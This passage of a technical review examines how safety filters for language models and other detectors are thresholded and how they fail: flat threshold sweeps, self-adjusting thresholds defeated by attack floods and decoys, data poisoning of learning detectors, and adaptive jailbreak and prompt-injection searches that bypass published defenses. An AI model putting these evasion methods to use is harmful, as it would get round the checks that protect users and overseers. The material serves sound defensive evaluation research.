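Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 nearly eliminates false alarms, but the filter then misses a quarter of the 200 unsafe XSTest questions, 30 of which score between the two thresholds. Only 7 of the 520 AdvBench prompts score in that range, so a developer who tested on AdvBench alone would see the hit rate barely change and might conclude that 0.90 is the better setting. Neither set consists of jailbreaks or was written to get past Jev.

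The whole system pairs the filter with a small language model that sometimes refuses by itself. Without the filter, the model answered 73.2% of the 720 harmful prompts, where "answered" means only that the system did not refuse. With the filter at a threshold of 0.50, the system answered 2.4%. In a manual check of 40 answers from the unfiltered model, 34 were harmful and six were safe, so 73.2% overstates how often the model did harm. The filter also raised refusals of safe XSTest questions from 1.2% to 10.8%.

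The threshold also affects the whole system. Raising it to 0.765 cut refusals of safe questions to 4.0% but increased answers to unsafe XSTest questions from 7.5% to 14.5%. The answer rate on AdvBench stayed below 1%.

Results on a single attack family can be even more sensitive to the threshold than results on a whole benchmark. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) swept the threshold of a small local filter on a general collection of harmful prompts and on 60 prompts made with DrAttack, a method that hides harmful requests in harmless-looking templates.

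| Threshold | Hit rate, general collection | Hit rate, DrAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 98.7% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 98.1% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 97.6% | 58% |
| 0.06 | 97.0% | 33% |
| 0.07 | 96.5% | 0% |
| 0.25 (default) | 95.9% | 0% |

Both columns barely change between thresholds of 0.07 and 0.25, yet the filter misses every DrAttack prompt throughout this range. If Ahmed and colleagues had added these 60 prompts to the 2,568 other harmful prompts in their test set, missing all of them would have lowered the overall hit rate by only about two percentage points.

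Ahmed and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.03 for prompts that look like DrAttack, and report that none of 2,000 benign prompts scored that high. This is hard to reconcile with their main test, where the filter's precision of 95.2% at a higher threshold, 0.25, implies roughly 120 false alarms. The sweep shows convincingly that the default setting fails on DrAttack, but it is unclear how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause.

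### What sweeps are good for

A developer choosing an operating point needs to test a range of thresholds, because the default is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the F1 of two widely used guard models, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-3, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so both scored below their best at the usual 0.5. A third model, Gemma-3, flagged too many harmless inputs, and changing the threshold could do little to fix this because it barely affected the model's results.

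The best threshold for one dataset may not suit another. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) describes a detector that flags a prompt only when two scores both pass their thresholds. On ToxicChat, the best thresholds were about 0.25 for the first score and 0.40 for the second. On XSTest, the second score still worked well at thresholds up to 0.50. In the Jev study, the best threshold was 0.60 when the researchers measured F1 for classifying prompts, but 0.74 when they used a similar measure of the whole system's decisions.

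A threshold chosen by a sweep also needs checking on data the sweep did not use. The Jev researchers chose a threshold on 60% of their prompts, with the requirement that the system refuse no more than 10% of safe questions. On the remaining 40%, it refused 14% of them. That part contained only 100 safe questions, so chance could explain the difference, but an operator who had promised to stay below 10% would still have exceeded that limit.

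Sweeps can also reveal fragile settings that a summary such as AUROC hides. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detectors that ranked attacks well overall but whose performance collapsed at strict operating points. It attributes this to poorly calibrated scores, though it did not test calibration directly.

Sometimes a sweep shows that no threshold will solve the problem. Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa-based detector five times with different random seeds, each time choosing the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.010 to 0.904, but test F1 was always close to 0.988, which makes the filter extremely stable by the usual measures.

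They then gave the same detector 1,472 hard negatives that discuss security or resemble instructions. In one of the five training runs, 63% of these scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. The false-alarm rate on hard negatives therefore also changed little as the threshold moved, but few operators would accept a rate that high. Across all five runs at a threshold of 0.5, the detector blocked an average of 38% of the hard negatives, compared with 1.2% of the benign prompts in the ordinary test set.

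Shire and Kim tested every threshold and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking no more than 10% of the 872 hard negatives taken from public datasets. Among thresholds that met the F1 condition, the lowest false-alarm rate averaged 22.6% across the five runs. This result is more useful to a developer than the plateau because it shows that the detector needs different training data or a different design, and that further tuning would not help.

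### How new attacks can fill the gap

A plateau can disappear when the evaluator scores more prompts of the same kind. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained a filter based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on 100 toxic and 100 benign items from ToxiGen, a public dataset. All the toxic items scored at least 0.80, so the hit rate was 100% at every threshold up to 0.80. But when they scored 10,000 toxic items from the same dataset, some scored 0.07 or lower. By the 3/n rule, zero misses in 100 items was compatible with up to 300 misses in 10,000.

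Kezins and colleagues also looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on sampling. They drew a box around the filter's internal representations of the known toxic items and calculated the lowest score at any point inside it. For this filter and two smaller ones, the lowest score was below the threshold, so the calculation could not certify that any of the filters would block everything inside its box. A point that scores below the threshold isn't an attack, because it may not correspond to any text a person could write.

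Suppose a filter is tested on 1,000 attacks, of which 980 score above 0.9 and 20 below 0.1, and on 1,000 benign requests, of which 30 score above 0.9 and the rest below 0.1. Every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, because no scores fall in that gap. Then 240 attacks of a new kind arrive, with scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Threshold | Hit rate, old attacks | Hit rate, new attacks | Hit rate, all attacks |
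|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 50% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 17% | 82% |

The filter and the benign requests are the same as before, and the false-alarm rate is still 3% at every threshold in the table. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter misses five-sixths of the new attacks, and at 0.3 it misses a sixth, although the original sweep was flat and gave developers no reason to prefer either setting. The last column assumes that attackers keep sending the old attacks in the same numbers, but attackers who search for low-scoring inputs would switch to the new kind, and the hit rate would then approach the figures in the middle column.

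## Thresholds that adjust themselves during a flood

When attackers find requests that score just below a fixed threshold, the filter keeps missing them until someone lowers the threshold. Some systems avoid this delay by resetting the threshold automatically based on recent traffic or errors. But attackers write part of that traffic, so the attack share, which has no effect on the hit rate at a fixed threshold, affects where an automatic threshold is set.

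### Blocking a fixed fraction of recent traffic

The simplest design blocks any request whose score is in the top fraction α of recent scores. With α at 1% and a window of 10,000 scores, the threshold is the 100th-highest score in the window. The rule needs no labels, and it keeps the number of blocked requests predictable.

Suppose attacks make up a share ε of the traffic and every attack scores higher than every benign request, so the filter ranks requests perfectly. Out of N requests, the rule blocks the αN with the highest scores. If ε is at most α, it blocks all εN attacks and fills the rest of its quota with benign requests. If ε is greater than α, the quota runs out before the attacks do, and the fraction of attacks that get through is

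(εN − αN) / εN = (ε − α) / ε

The table shows the results for α = 1%.

| Attack share | Attacks let through | Benign requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 0% | 100% |

At a 50% attack share, 98% of attacks get through, although any fixed threshold between the benign and attack scores would have stopped them all. The usual monitoring figures don't reveal this failure because the system still blocks 1% of requests, its precision is 100%, and benign users have no reason to complain.

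No filter's hit rate can exceed α/ε, and a filter that ranks requests imperfectly does worse because high-scoring benign requests use up part of the quota.

The failure can also happen quickly. If the window held no attacks before the flood, the threshold reaches the attack scores once the window contains more than 100 attacks, which takes about 200 requests at a 50% share. A longer window delays the failure, but also delays useful adjustments. Attackers don't need to send many of the attacks they care about. If conspicuous decoys make up slightly more than 1% of traffic, they fill the quota, and every attack that scores lower than the decoys gets through.

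An operator can avoid this by computing the threshold from stored benign requests instead of live traffic. A flood then has no effect on the threshold unless attackers get their own requests into the stored set, as they might if the operator refreshes it from live traffic. Shire and Kim relate the effort this takes to an order statistic of the stored set, meaning a score's position when the scores are sorted. For example, if the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 stored scores, ten planted requests with very high scores are enough to raise it.

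### Tightening the threshold after harm

Another kind of controller lowers the threshold when something harmful gets through and raises it when nothing does. Suppose it is set to keep missed attacks at 0.1% of all requests. A filter that catches 95% of attacks meets this target when attacks are 2% of traffic. When attacks are 80% of traffic, the filter can miss only one in 800. If scores follow the idealized bell curves used earlier, the controller has to lower the threshold until the filter blocks about 25% of benign requests, up from 2%.

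That may be the right decision if missed attacks do enough harm. But it also lets attackers disrupt the service by sending so many attacks that other people's requests get blocked. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes a related tactic in which an attacker sends so much nonsense that the false alarms force the operator to turn the detector off.

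The quota rule keeps the amount of blocking constant and lets harm vary, while the harm-based controller does the reverse.

### Keeping a long-run average on target

Much of the theory of self-adjusting thresholds comes from conformal inference, a group of statistical methods that put a range around a model's forecast so that the range contains the true value a chosen fraction of the time, such as 90%. The standard guarantee assumes that future data resemble past data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this assumption by adjusting the method after every forecast:

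αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, and αₜ is the working error rate that sets the width of the range in round t. The term errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ is the step size. In the experiments, α was 0.1 and γ was 0.005. A miss lowered αₜ by 0.0045, which widened the next range, and a hit raised it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level when 10% of forecasts miss.

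Gibbs and Candès prove that after T rounds, for any sequence of data,

|average error − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof first shows that αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide, so the next forecast can't miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next forecast must miss and αₜ falls. Each round's error changes αₜ by a known amount, so limiting how far αₜ can move also limits how far the total number of misses can stray from the target. With the settings above and α₁ = 0.1, the total is never more than 181 misses above or below the target, however long the method runs. The error rate could still be off by 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, but by at most 0.18 percentage points after 100,000.

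Several later studies stress how general this setting is. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025), for example, notes that a malicious adversary could even be choosing the data.

To apply the method to a safety filter, a developer has to decide what counts as an error. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) writes the update in terms of the threshold, which rises after an error and falls slightly otherwise. If an error means a blocked benign request, the rule controls the false-alarm rate, but someone has to identify the benign requests. If the system has no labels and counts every blocked request as an error, the rule keeps the blocked share of all traffic at α, as the quota rule does, and a flood defeats it in the same way.

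Even with perfect labels, the bound allows errors to cluster. With Gibbs and Candès's settings, an adversary could supply 1,800 rounds without a miss, raising αₜ from 0.1 to 1, and then cause 223 misses in a row. The overall error rate would be 11%, close to the target. The average also weights all errors equally, so they could all come from one attack family or include the most harmful requests.

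Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. They show results for four stocks, chosen from twelve because a version without adjustment clearly failed on them. With adjustment, the error rate stayed near 10% in windows of 500 trading days, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Those markets changed drastically, but nobody changed them to defeat the forecasts. Gibbs and Candès also note that a larger step size lets the method adapt faster but makes αₜ more volatile.

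The earlier work also had a result about shorter periods, but it needed stronger assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists three, including that the size of the shift is known in advance, and says that none can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. It gives a new short-term bound without those three. Part of the analysis still assumes that the distribution of scores is fairly smooth, an assumption an attacker could violate by concentrating requests just below the threshold.

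Keeping the average close to its target also makes the threshold less steady. After a million rounds, a perfectly chosen fixed threshold with a 10% error rate would typically end up about 300 errors above or below the expected 100,000 by chance. Gibbs and Candès's method has to stay within 181, so it keeps moving the threshold to offset chance errors, even when the traffic hasn't changed. Gui and colleagues prove that if the allowed gap between the average and its target has to shrink faster than 1/√T over T rounds, any method must have larger round-to-round errors in steady traffic than an unconstrained method would need. With a looser limit, one algorithm can do well on both measures.

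### Controlling the worst outcomes

Average harm is a poor target when a few answers do most of the harm. Chen and colleagues therefore control the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss among the worst outcomes. At β = 0.85, this means the worst 15%. Suppose 17 of 20 answers are harmless and the other three have harm scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The average harm is 0.06, but the CVaR is 0.4.

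CVaR is harder to control than an average because an answer's place among the worst 15% depends on all the other answers. Chen and colleagues use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that turns it into a minimization problem:

CVaR = min over c of [c + average of (Rₜ − c)₊ / (1 − β)]

Rₜ is the harm in round t, and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best c lies at the boundary of the worst 15%. If c were known in advance, the controller would only have to control an average.

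Since it doesn't, it makes two updates in every round. The inner update estimates the boundary. It chooses the value cₜ that would have minimized the total over past rounds, with a penalty for moving away from the middle of the range that matters less as data accumulate. The outer update moves the threshold λₜ, above which the system withholds an answer:

ℓₜ = cₜ + (Rₜ − cₜ)₊ / (1 − β)

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − γ(ℓₜ − α)

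Chen and colleagues used a target α of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.05. If cₜ is 0.05, then ℓₜ is 0.05 after a harmless answer, and the threshold rises by 0.0025. With the same cₜ, ℓₜ is 3.05 after an answer with a harm score of 0.5, and the threshold falls by 0.1475. If cₜ stays at 0.05, it takes 59 harmless answers to reverse that drop.

Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds

CVaR ≤ α + C/√T

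for any sequence of losses, even if an opponent chooses each round's losses after seeing the threshold. C depends on the settings and not on the data. The margin shrinks more slowly than the 1/T possible for an average, which they attribute to the cost of learning from rare events.

The constants in the proof are large. With the settings above, the margin after 10,000 rounds is still about 0.2, so the theorem guarantees only that the CVaR is at most about 0.3. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take more than three million rounds. These are worst-case figures, but in the experiments the CVaR quickly settled near its target.

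The toxicity experiment used answers that the small open model Llama 3.2-3B wrote to prompts from a public collection. A classifier trained on a biased sample gave each answer a toxicity score, which the controller compared with its threshold. The public classifier Detoxify gave each answer a second score, which served as the true harm score in place of human ratings.

In each round, the researchers ranked several candidate answers by the first classifier's score and drew one from a random position. In the uniform stream, every position was always equally likely. In the adversarial stream, the draws moved gradually toward the most toxic answers. In the jumping stream, the draws became more toxic overall but with sudden spikes and dips, and the average position ranged from the 33rd to the 83rd percentile.

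The CVaR stayed close to 0.1 in all three streams but fluctuated more in the adversarial and jumping streams. The threshold stayed in a fairly narrow band in the uniform stream but fell substantially in the other two. In the jumping stream, the threshold also dropped when the answers suddenly became more toxic and recovered when they became milder.

Chen and colleagues compared the controller with a fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples. The fixed threshold was so strict that the CVaR stayed well below the target. In this experiment, the controller therefore helped by withholding fewer answers, not by preventing more harm. The results include the CVaR and the threshold but not the share of harmless answers withheld, so it is unclear how much the falling threshold made the system less useful to users.

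This drawback matters because the guarantee depends on the system being able to withhold every answer, which makes the loss zero by definition. A low enough threshold can therefore always bring the measured risk down, even if the filter's scores are unrelated to harm. Against a strong attacker, the system could meet its target by blocking so many answers that it becomes almost useless.

The streams didn't include an attacker who optimized against the filter by looking for harmful answers with low scores. The researchers chose more toxic answers using the same score that the controller compared with its threshold, so the filter could detect the added toxicity. The theorem also covers an attacker who looks for low-scoring harmful answers, but the threshold might have to fall so far that few harmless answers would get through.

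The controller also needs a true harm score for every delivered answer before its next update, which would be hard to supply on a busy service. If reviewers found only half the harm, a controller that regulates average harm would hold the detected harm at its target, so the total harm let through would be about twice what was intended. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a related problem with an adaptive adversary, in which the learner sees the true label only if its prediction set contained that label.

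Even with complete feedback, risk can exceed the target for a while. Chen and colleagues also used their controller to divide a portfolio between US stocks and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. The CVaR over rolling 180-day periods stayed near the target on average but rose modestly during the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the turbulence that began in 2020.

### How much of the data an attacker needs

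Researchers studied attacks on self-adjusting detectors long before language models. Kloft and Laskov analyzed a detector that represents each web request as a point and accepts any point within a fixed distance of the center of recent traffic. The center moves as the detector learns from the requests it accepts, so an attacker can send requests just inside the boundary to drag the center toward an attack that the detector would otherwise reject. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state and can add data but not change existing data.

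If the attacker controls all new traffic and the detector stores a limited number of points, the center moves in proportion to the number of planted requests. In tests with 20 real exploits, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the 250 training points, and sometimes none.

If the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic, benign requests keep pulling the center back. With a memory of n points and the center displaced by D radii, planted requests push it forward by ν/n per round on average, while benign requests pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

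D = ν / (1 − ν)

With a 5% share of the traffic, an attacker can move the center by at most about 0.05 radii on average, even with unlimited time. The 20 exploits were between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov checked this with an exploit that needed 15.2% in theory. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

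They considered such shares expensive to reach on a popular website. That is reasonable in normal conditions, but in a flood attackers may already have them. At an 80% share, the formula gives a limit of four radii, more than 20 times what the hardest of these exploits required.

This simple formula assumes that the detector keeps learning from all benign requests, even those outside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov also analyze a version that rejects such requests but stops learning and returns to a safe state when its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit, which they suggest setting at 0.5% for their data. This safeguard needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, and therefore a steady supply of requests known to be benign.

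An attacker may need far less data if each planted item is large. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. Each planted e-mail contained tens of thousands of ordinary words and was correctly labeled as spam. After training on these e-mails, SpamBayes treated those words as signs of spam in legitimate mail. When the planted e-mails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

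Planted e-mails can make up only 1% of messages but contain a very large share of the words. At 2%, they contained over six times as many words and other text fragments as the whole original collection. An operator who monitored only the number of messages would greatly underestimate the attackers' influence.

Nelson and colleagues tried self-adjusting thresholds as a defense. SpamBayes uses two thresholds to sort mail into legitimate, unsure and spam. Because the attack raises the scores of legitimate mail and spam together, they expected new thresholds to still separate the two. They trained the filter on half the data, attack messages included, and used the scores of the other half to set the thresholds.

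In a preliminary test, this defense never classified legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the mail. The new thresholds protected legitimate mail, but the filter lost most of its ability to identify spam because the attack had damaged the ranking of messages as well as shifting their scores.

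Nelson and colleagues had more success with a defense that tests how each message affects accuracy before adding it to the training data. In a small test, it rejected every e-mail of this kind and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect planted e-mails aimed at one particular future message, because those did little damage to accuracy on the messages used for checking.

*WAPP* (2026) reports that some input fields are vulnerable to even less planted data. It describes a web application firewall, which checks requests before they reach a website. The firewall learns from live traffic what normal input to each field looks like and blocks everything else. Without protection, its rule for a username field blocked all ten test attacks after training on clean data. When 0.2% of the training records were malicious, the rule let through 17% of attacks on average. At 0.5% it let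 through half, and at 1% all of them.

The amount of planted data an attacker needs depends on what the system learns. A few extreme values hardly move an average, so Kloft and Laskov's detector withstood attacks in which several percent of the traffic was planted. A threshold set at the top 1% of scores fails once high-scoring attacks make up more than 1% of the data. A rule that permits any character found in the training data can fail after a single bad record.

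The WAPP system uses seven signals to try to keep malicious records from affecting its rules, such as whether a record came from a source with repeated warnings and whether enough different addresses used the same page. In the main test, 116 of the 1,196 training records (9.7%) were malicious.

| | No protection | All seven signals |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that accepted at least one attack | 73% | 11% |
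| Test attacks let through | 35% | 9% |
| Combined resilience score | 53% | 90% |

The score rose from 53% to 90%, but it is one minus the harmonic mean of the two failure rates, not the share of malicious records blocked. The system left 40 of the 116 malicious records in the training data. The most useful signal limits their effect by permitting a special character in a field only if that character appears in at least 90% of the recorded values.

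This limit also held against an attacker who spread malicious records over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours to satisfy other signals. The target character never appeared in more than half of the values, so the rules let no attacks through. According to the study, this doesn't show resistance to every adaptive attacker. A flood that supplied more than 90% of a field's values could still get past this limit.

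No attacks got through at any level of planted data up to 10%, but the protection was also very strict with legitimate input. The false alarm rate was only 2.2% in the main test, but that test had no free text with varied punctuation. In a separate test of the default settings, the system blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in a free-text field, so few operators could use it on comment fields.

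### Filters that retrain or reweight themselves

Some recent designs for moderating text change the classifier as well as the threshold. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares recent comments with a reference batch on seven measures and updates the classifier if any of them rises too far. The measures include the difference in wording, the rate of attacks on people's identities, the classifier's uncertainty, its average toxicity score and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. The limit is 0.30 for the difference in wording and half a percentage point for the rise in missed toxic comments.

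An update trains the classifier on 800 labeled examples, mostly ones it is likely to get wrong. The system then uses a separate sample to choose a new threshold. Among the thresholds that catch at least 85% of toxic comments in that sample, if there are any, it chooses the one with the highest F1, averaged over toxic and harmless comments.

In later comments from Civil Comments, a public collection, the wording had changed too little to trigger an update. However, identity attacks had risen by 3.25 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.23 points, and both increases triggered an update. The update raised the hit rate from 84.5% to 87.8%. The published figures imply that the false-alarm rate stayed at about 21%, so the filter caught more toxic comments without wrongly flagging a larger share of harmless ones.

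The second test moved a classifier from ordinary toxic comments to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The hit rate rose from 71.1% to 85.2%, but by the same calculation the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from flagging more comments, toxic and harmless alike. F1 hardly changed. Xin, Cai and colleagues also report better hit rates than an update with 800 random examples achieved, but their figures for the random update imply a different share of toxic comments in the test data, so that comparison is hard to trust.

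Several of the triggers would respond to a higher share of attacks in traffic even if the classifier worked as well as before. If a filter catches 95% of attacks, the ones it misses make up 0.1% of all requests when attacks are 2% of traffic, and 4% when attacks are 80%. This increase of 3.9 percentage points is nearly eight times the limit for missed toxic comments. A flood of familiar attacks could therefore trigger retraining on examples written mostly by attackers. Labeling those examples correctly wouldn't remove the danger, because the e-mails that damaged SpamBayes were correctly labeled too.

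Xin, Cai and colleagues had correct labels for all their test data and ran every experiment offline. They note that a live system may get labels late or have to use weaker signals, such as disagreement between models.

*A Real-Time, Self-Tuning Moderator Framework for Adversarial Prompt Detection* (Zhang, 2025) describes RTST, a system that keeps its threshold at zero and adjusts how it scores prompts instead. A language model picks the five descriptions that best fit a prompt from a list that initially has 30, such as using straightforward language or seeking prohibited content. Supportive descriptions add to the score, adversarial ones subtract from it and neutral ones have no effect. A second model reviews the result and makes the final decision. It can also change a description's weight by 0.01 or add a new adversarial description, which affects the scores of later prompts.

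Zhang used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the protected model and the moderator. On 65 prompts from an automated jailbreak method, the attack success rate fell from 63.1% without the moderator to 3.1% with it. On two other attack sets, it fell from 12.0% and 35.4% to zero. But the refusal rate on 800 harmless or controversial prompts rose from 12.3% to 24.8%.

The moderator provided most of this protection even without self-tuning. In a separate test with 200 attacks and 200 benign prompts, it missed 12% of attacks with its starting weights and tuning switched off, and 9% with tuning switched on. The difference is six attacks, which chance could explain. The model without the moderator had failed to stop 70%. Each adjustment is also small, so doubling a weight from its starting value of 1 would take 100 of them.

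Small steps limit how much one prompt can change the system, but they also slow its response to a sudden flood. New descriptions can have a larger effect, and the reviewing model proposes them after reading prompts or answers that an attacker may have influenced. Zhang tested the system on published prompts in random order, but not against an attacker who tried to influence the reviewing model's adjustments over many requests.

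## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the filter

A filter can block 99.9% of a fixed attack set and still fail against someone who keeps revising one request until it gets through, because the block rate is an average over the set and this attacker needs only one success.

### The average attack and the lowest score

Write s(x) for the score that a filter gives an input x, and t for the threshold. A fixed attack set is a sample from some larger collection of attacks, D. The fraction of the sample that gets through is an estimate of

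average miss rate = probability that s(x) < t, for x drawn from D

An adaptive test concerns a different set, B. It contains every input that the attacker could produce within the budget and that would still do the intended harm. The filter withstands this attacker only if

the lowest s(x) for any x in B is at least t

A single input below the threshold breaks this condition, however rare such inputs are in D. A larger sample from D makes the average more precise but gives no information about inputs that D lacks. A flat threshold sweep shows only that no attack in the test scored in the swept range, so it doesn't limit the minimum either.

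Real language is far less orderly than this idealized example, but suppose a harmful request has 20 places where the attacker can choose between two wordings. That makes 1,048,576 versions, and only one scores below the threshold. A developer who tests 10,000 versions at random has a 99% chance of seeing no misses. An attacker who guesses at random and learns only whether each try was refused needs about half a million tries on average. But if the filter returns its score, and every correct choice lowers the score slightly, the attacker can settle the 20 places one at a time and needs at most 21 tries. The miss rate across all versions is about one in a million in every case.

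A successful adaptive attack shows that the filter can be bypassed, regardless of its average performance. If the attack fails, a better attacker may still succeed, so an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

Developers also need to run a new adaptive attack at each threshold they test, instead of applying different thresholds to stored results. The attacker stops searching once an input scores below the threshold, so many successful inputs may score just under it. A slightly lower threshold would block most of those inputs and look much safer than it is, because a real attacker would have kept searching.

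### Attacks built for a model without a filter

Researchers developed most published jailbreaks against language models that had no filter. Xin and colleagues tested ten such jailbreaks on seven language models, using 417 harmful requests. They then ran the resulting prompts and answers through six filters to see which ones each filter would flag.

In the experiments, at least one filter could detect nearly every attack method. One automated method, TAP, succeeded on 98% of requests against the open model Mistral-7B. OpenAI's moderation service flagged neither the prompt nor the answer in 28% of cases, compared with 8% for the open filter LlamaGuard and 1% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter. Across all combinations of attack and model, o3 never let more than 9% through.

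Detection by "at least one filter" is weaker than it sounds, because an operator has to choose a filter before knowing the attack, or run several and accept all their false alarms. Xin and colleagues name PromptGuard and o3 as especially effective, but in a separate test PromptGuard flagged every benign request, so its near-perfect hit rate has no value. The o3 filter flagged 14% of the benign requests and took about seven seconds per sample. The other four filters flagged 5% to 12%. An operator who ran every filter except PromptGuard would block between 14% and 43% of these requests, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. The requests were on sensitive topics, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

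Xin and colleagues also ran a small test with an attacker who adapts to the filter. The attack, TAP, rewrites a request over several rounds while a language model scores the answers for harm. The standard version stopped once an answer got the top score, while the adaptive version also required that answer to pass OpenAI's moderation filter.

Changing only the stopping rule raised the attack's success rate against the filter from 28.4% to 88.3%. With no filter, the rate was 97.6%. The filter therefore lowered success by 69 percentage points when the attacker ignored it, but by only 9 points when the attacker took it into account. The average search grew from 2.0 rounds to 3.4. Xin and colleagues correctly conclude that filters make jailbreaking more work, but 1.4 extra rounds is little extra work. The test covered one filter, one attack method and one target model.

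### Changing one setting of an attack

Some adaptive tests vary one feature of the attack, chosen using knowledge of the defense. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDiR, which protects AI agents against attackers who spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking requests. ReDiR condenses the conversation into eight vectors and adds them to the model's input before every action. On 365 harmful tasks, it cut the attack success rate against the open model Qwen3.5-9B from 62.2% to 5.5%.

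An attacker who knows about this design might try to dilute the evidence with irrelevant conversation. Dai and colleagues tested this by inserting up to eight benign requests before the last harmful one. The success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10.0%, and they concluded that a longer benign history does not systematically weaken the defense.

The test used 30 tasks, so these rates represent two or three successes. The 95% confidence range for the true rate is about 1% to 22% with two successes and about 2% to 27% with three. The true success rate could have doubled between two settings without the test detecting it.

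The totals also conceal opposite changes in the three groups of ten tasks:

| Benign requests added | Successes, file system | Successes, terminal | Successes, database | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Chance could explain the rise in the file-system group. But an attacker doesn't have to use the same setting for every task. Someone who tried each task at every setting would have completed at least 5 of the 30 tasks (17%), including three file-system tasks, one terminal task and one database task. No single setting exceeded 10%.

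The attacker in this test also never revised anything after a failure. Like a threshold sweep, the test varied one quantity and covered only the values tried.

### Searches aimed at the defense

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. Four of the defenses are filters, three add instructions to the model's prompt, three retrain the model, and two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden test phrase.

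An automated search tested eight defenses against prompt injection, with a language model proposing new versions of an attack based on the results of earlier ones. The search had up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The medians exclude scenarios in which the search failed.

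| Defense | Type | Success, fixed attack | Success, search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Retraining | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MELON | Hidden test | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 |
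| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Nasr and colleagues attacked the remaining four defenses with a model trained by reinforcement learning, using 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item. It succeeded on 98% of items against RPO, which adds an optimized instruction to the prompt. It succeeded on every item against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which are retrained models, and Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden key. A second method, which used the defended model's gradients, succeeded on 96% of items against RPO.

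The fixed attack succeeded almost as often with PromptGuard and Model Armor as with no filter, so it had already shown that these filters were weak. Its results were much more misleading for Protect AI and PIGuard, where it succeeded in only 15% and 0% of scenarios, while the adaptive search succeeded in 90% and 71%.

PIGuard still resisted the search better than the other filters, but it cut the agent's completion rate on benign tasks from 74% without a defense to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether its partial resistance would remain if the filter were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate. Any filter can resist attacks better by blocking more, so an adaptive attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the filter's false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

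A fixed test can also make a filter look effective when the protection comes from the model. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defense. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both with no defense and with PromptGuard, in 56% with Model Armor, and in 49% with PIGuard.

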